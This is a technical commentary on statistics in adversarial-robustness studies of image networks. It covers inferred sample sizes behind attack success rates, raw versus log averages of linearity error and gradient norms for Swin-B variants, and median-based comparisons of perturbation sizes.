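Different numbers of images may explain this. Zhang and colleagues say they used 500 images, but the attack success rates in the CIFAR-10 comparison fit much smaller counts. ResNet18's rates equal 17/74 and 66/74, ViT-B-16's equal 13/33 and 32/33, and the rates for the other two networks fit denominators of 77 and 84. These denominators would be the numbers of correctly classified images if each network had been tested on 100 images. The rates in the other table fit 111/375 and 325/375, and 375 is the number of correctly classified images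 expected from 500 at 75% accuracy.

If that is right, the attacks are only weak evidence for ranking ResNet18 above ViT-B-16. The success rates, 17 out of 74 and 13 out of 33, differ by 16 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10. Each image would also have five times as much influence on the Fisher averages.

Zhang and colleagues describe 500 images as enough for stable estimates and refer to an analysis of variance. That analysis covers PGD and CLEVER, which involve random choices, but leaves out both Fisher averages because their calculation is deterministic. Those averages would still change with a different sample of images. The ranking of architectures is also based on individual trained networks, so it does not account for variation between random seeds.

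The Fisher norm may also disagree with the attacks for reasons other than averaging. It is based on derivatives, which predict a network's response only to sufficiently small changes. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how small these changes must be for image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They increased a perturbation until the response differed from the linear prediction by more than 10% in size or direction, and called the perturbation's size at that point the departure scale.

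For each of the seven main encoders, at least 90% of images reached this point along the most sensitive direction before the root-mean-square pixel change was 0.1 grey levels, on a scale from 0 to 255. PGD can change pixels by up to 8 grey levels, so a network could have a small Fisher norm at an image and still be easy to attack. But the seven encoders had no adversarial training, so the result may not apply to Zhang and colleagues' networks.

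### Raw and log statistics for the same networks

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report both raw and log statistics of the local linearity error for three versions of the transformer Swin-B: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with gradient regularisation, which penalises large input gradients on unmodified images. The error is small when the loss is close to linear near an image. To calculate it, they add two random perturbations to the image, interpolate between the two losses, and average the squared difference between the result and the actual loss at the interpolated image.

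The comparison used 10,000 ImageNet images and added 10⁻¹⁷ before taking logs. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under AutoAttack with pixel changes of up to 4/255.

| Training | Robust accuracy | Mean error | Standard deviation | Base-10 logs, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 3.55 × 10⁻³ | 2.69 × 10⁻² | −4.57 ± 1.63 |
| Gradient regularisation | 51.58% | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.65 × 10⁻⁴ | −6.60 ± 1.43 |
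| Adversarial | 56.16% | 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.08 × 10⁻⁵ | −6.84 ± 1.48 |

All three rankings agree, but the size of the differences depends on whether the errors are averaged on a linear or a log scale. The arithmetic mean error with gradient regularisation is 2.3 times that with adversarial training, while the geometric mean is 1.7 times as large. If the images are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval is about 1.8 to 2.8 for the ratio of arithmetic means and a narrower 1.6 to 1.9 for the ratio of geometric means.

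The offset of 10⁻¹⁷ could affect this comparison because it puts each zero about ten orders of magnitude below a typical error for the two robust networks. If adversarial training produced 2.3 percentage points more zeros than gradient regularisation, the extra zeros alone would explain the gap of 0.24 between the log means. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues don't give the number of zeros, but they do say that adversarial training leaves more images with very small errors.

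These figures also test the lognormal formula, since both kinds of average are known. The formula uses the log statistics to predict arithmetic means of 0.031 for ordinary training, 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ for gradient regularisation and 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ for adversarial training, which are about nine, three and six times the actual means. Sampling error could explain a factor of about two, because 10,000 images would often miss the most extreme values of such wide distributions. The remaining discrepancy suggests that the upper tails are thinner than lognormal tails. The formula still ranks the networks correctly, but it shrinks the ratio between the two robust networks' means from 2.3 to 1.2.

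### Many tiny gradients and a slightly higher mean

Raw and log averages might disagree for two networks in the same study. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues plotted the absolute gradients of the adversarially trained Swin-B and their most robust gradient-regularised version on 1,000 images. The adversarially trained network had a slightly higher mean but more very small values. Its distribution had a bump between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁹, while the other network's tapered off at 10⁻⁹. Almost all of this difference came from the green channel.

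These are gradients of individual pixel values, not per-image norms, and each 224 × 224 image with three colours supplies about 150,000 of them. A low log mean over pixels doesn't imply a low log mean over images. Suppose an image has only two pixels, with gradients of 1 and 10⁻⁹ for one network and 0.4 and 0.4 for another. The geometric mean over pixels is 0.00003 for the first network and 0.4 for the second, but the gradients sum to 1 and 0.8, so the first network is more sensitive on this image by the usual norm, on a linear or a log scale.

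The adversarially trained network's per-image norms in the study form two clusters, mostly because misclassified images have large gradients. The gradient-regularised network has many more small norms on misclassified images than the adversarially trained network does. The geometric mean of the adversarially trained network's norms could fall between the two clusters and be typical of few images.

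The tiny gradients in the green channel also did not lead to a better training method. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues doubled the penalty on green gradients, robust accuracy fell from 51.66% to 51.38%.

On a separate set of 3,200 images, the mean Euclidean gradient norm was 0.31 for both robust networks, but the standard deviation was 0.67 with gradient regularisation and 0.44 with adversarial training. If both sets of norms were lognormal, the geometric means would be 0.13 and 0.18, so comparing geometric means would favour the network with lower robust accuracy. The two clusters make that assumption doubtful for the adversarially trained network, so it is uncertain which network has the lower geometric mean.

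A reversal can also come from noise, even when both comparisons use the arithmetic mean. On the same 3,200 images, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured normalised curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes relative to its size. The mean was 2.15 with gradient regularisation and 2.17 with adversarial training. In a rougher calculation on another sample of 1,000 images, gradient regularisation had the slightly higher mean. The first gap is about half a standard error, so neither order means much.

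### Comparisons that report medians

Szymkowiak and colleagues give the median and interquartile range of the departure scale, and the share of images below the smallest scale they tested, 0.0066 grey levels. For random directions, the medians run from 0.05 grey levels for the encoder CLIP to 0.31 for DINOv2. Along the most sensitive direction, four of the seven encoders have medians at or below the smallest scale tested, so these four can be ranked by the share of images below that scale but not by their medians.

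A comparison based on medians can also change depending on whether the researcher takes the ratio before or after the median. Shirian and colleagues chose medians because a few extreme perturbations would otherwise dominate. They divide the median under one condition by the median under another, and they point out that this differs from the median of the per-image ratios. Suppose three perturbations have sizes 1, 10 and 100 under the first condition and 20, 9 and 90 under the second. The median doubles from 10 to 20, but the median ratio is 0.9 because two of the three perturbations shrink by 10%.

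Shirian and colleagues also calculate each median only from the attacks that succeeded under that condition, so the two medians can cover different images, and a change in their ratio may partly reflect which attacks succeeded. They calculate paired differences separately where they report them.
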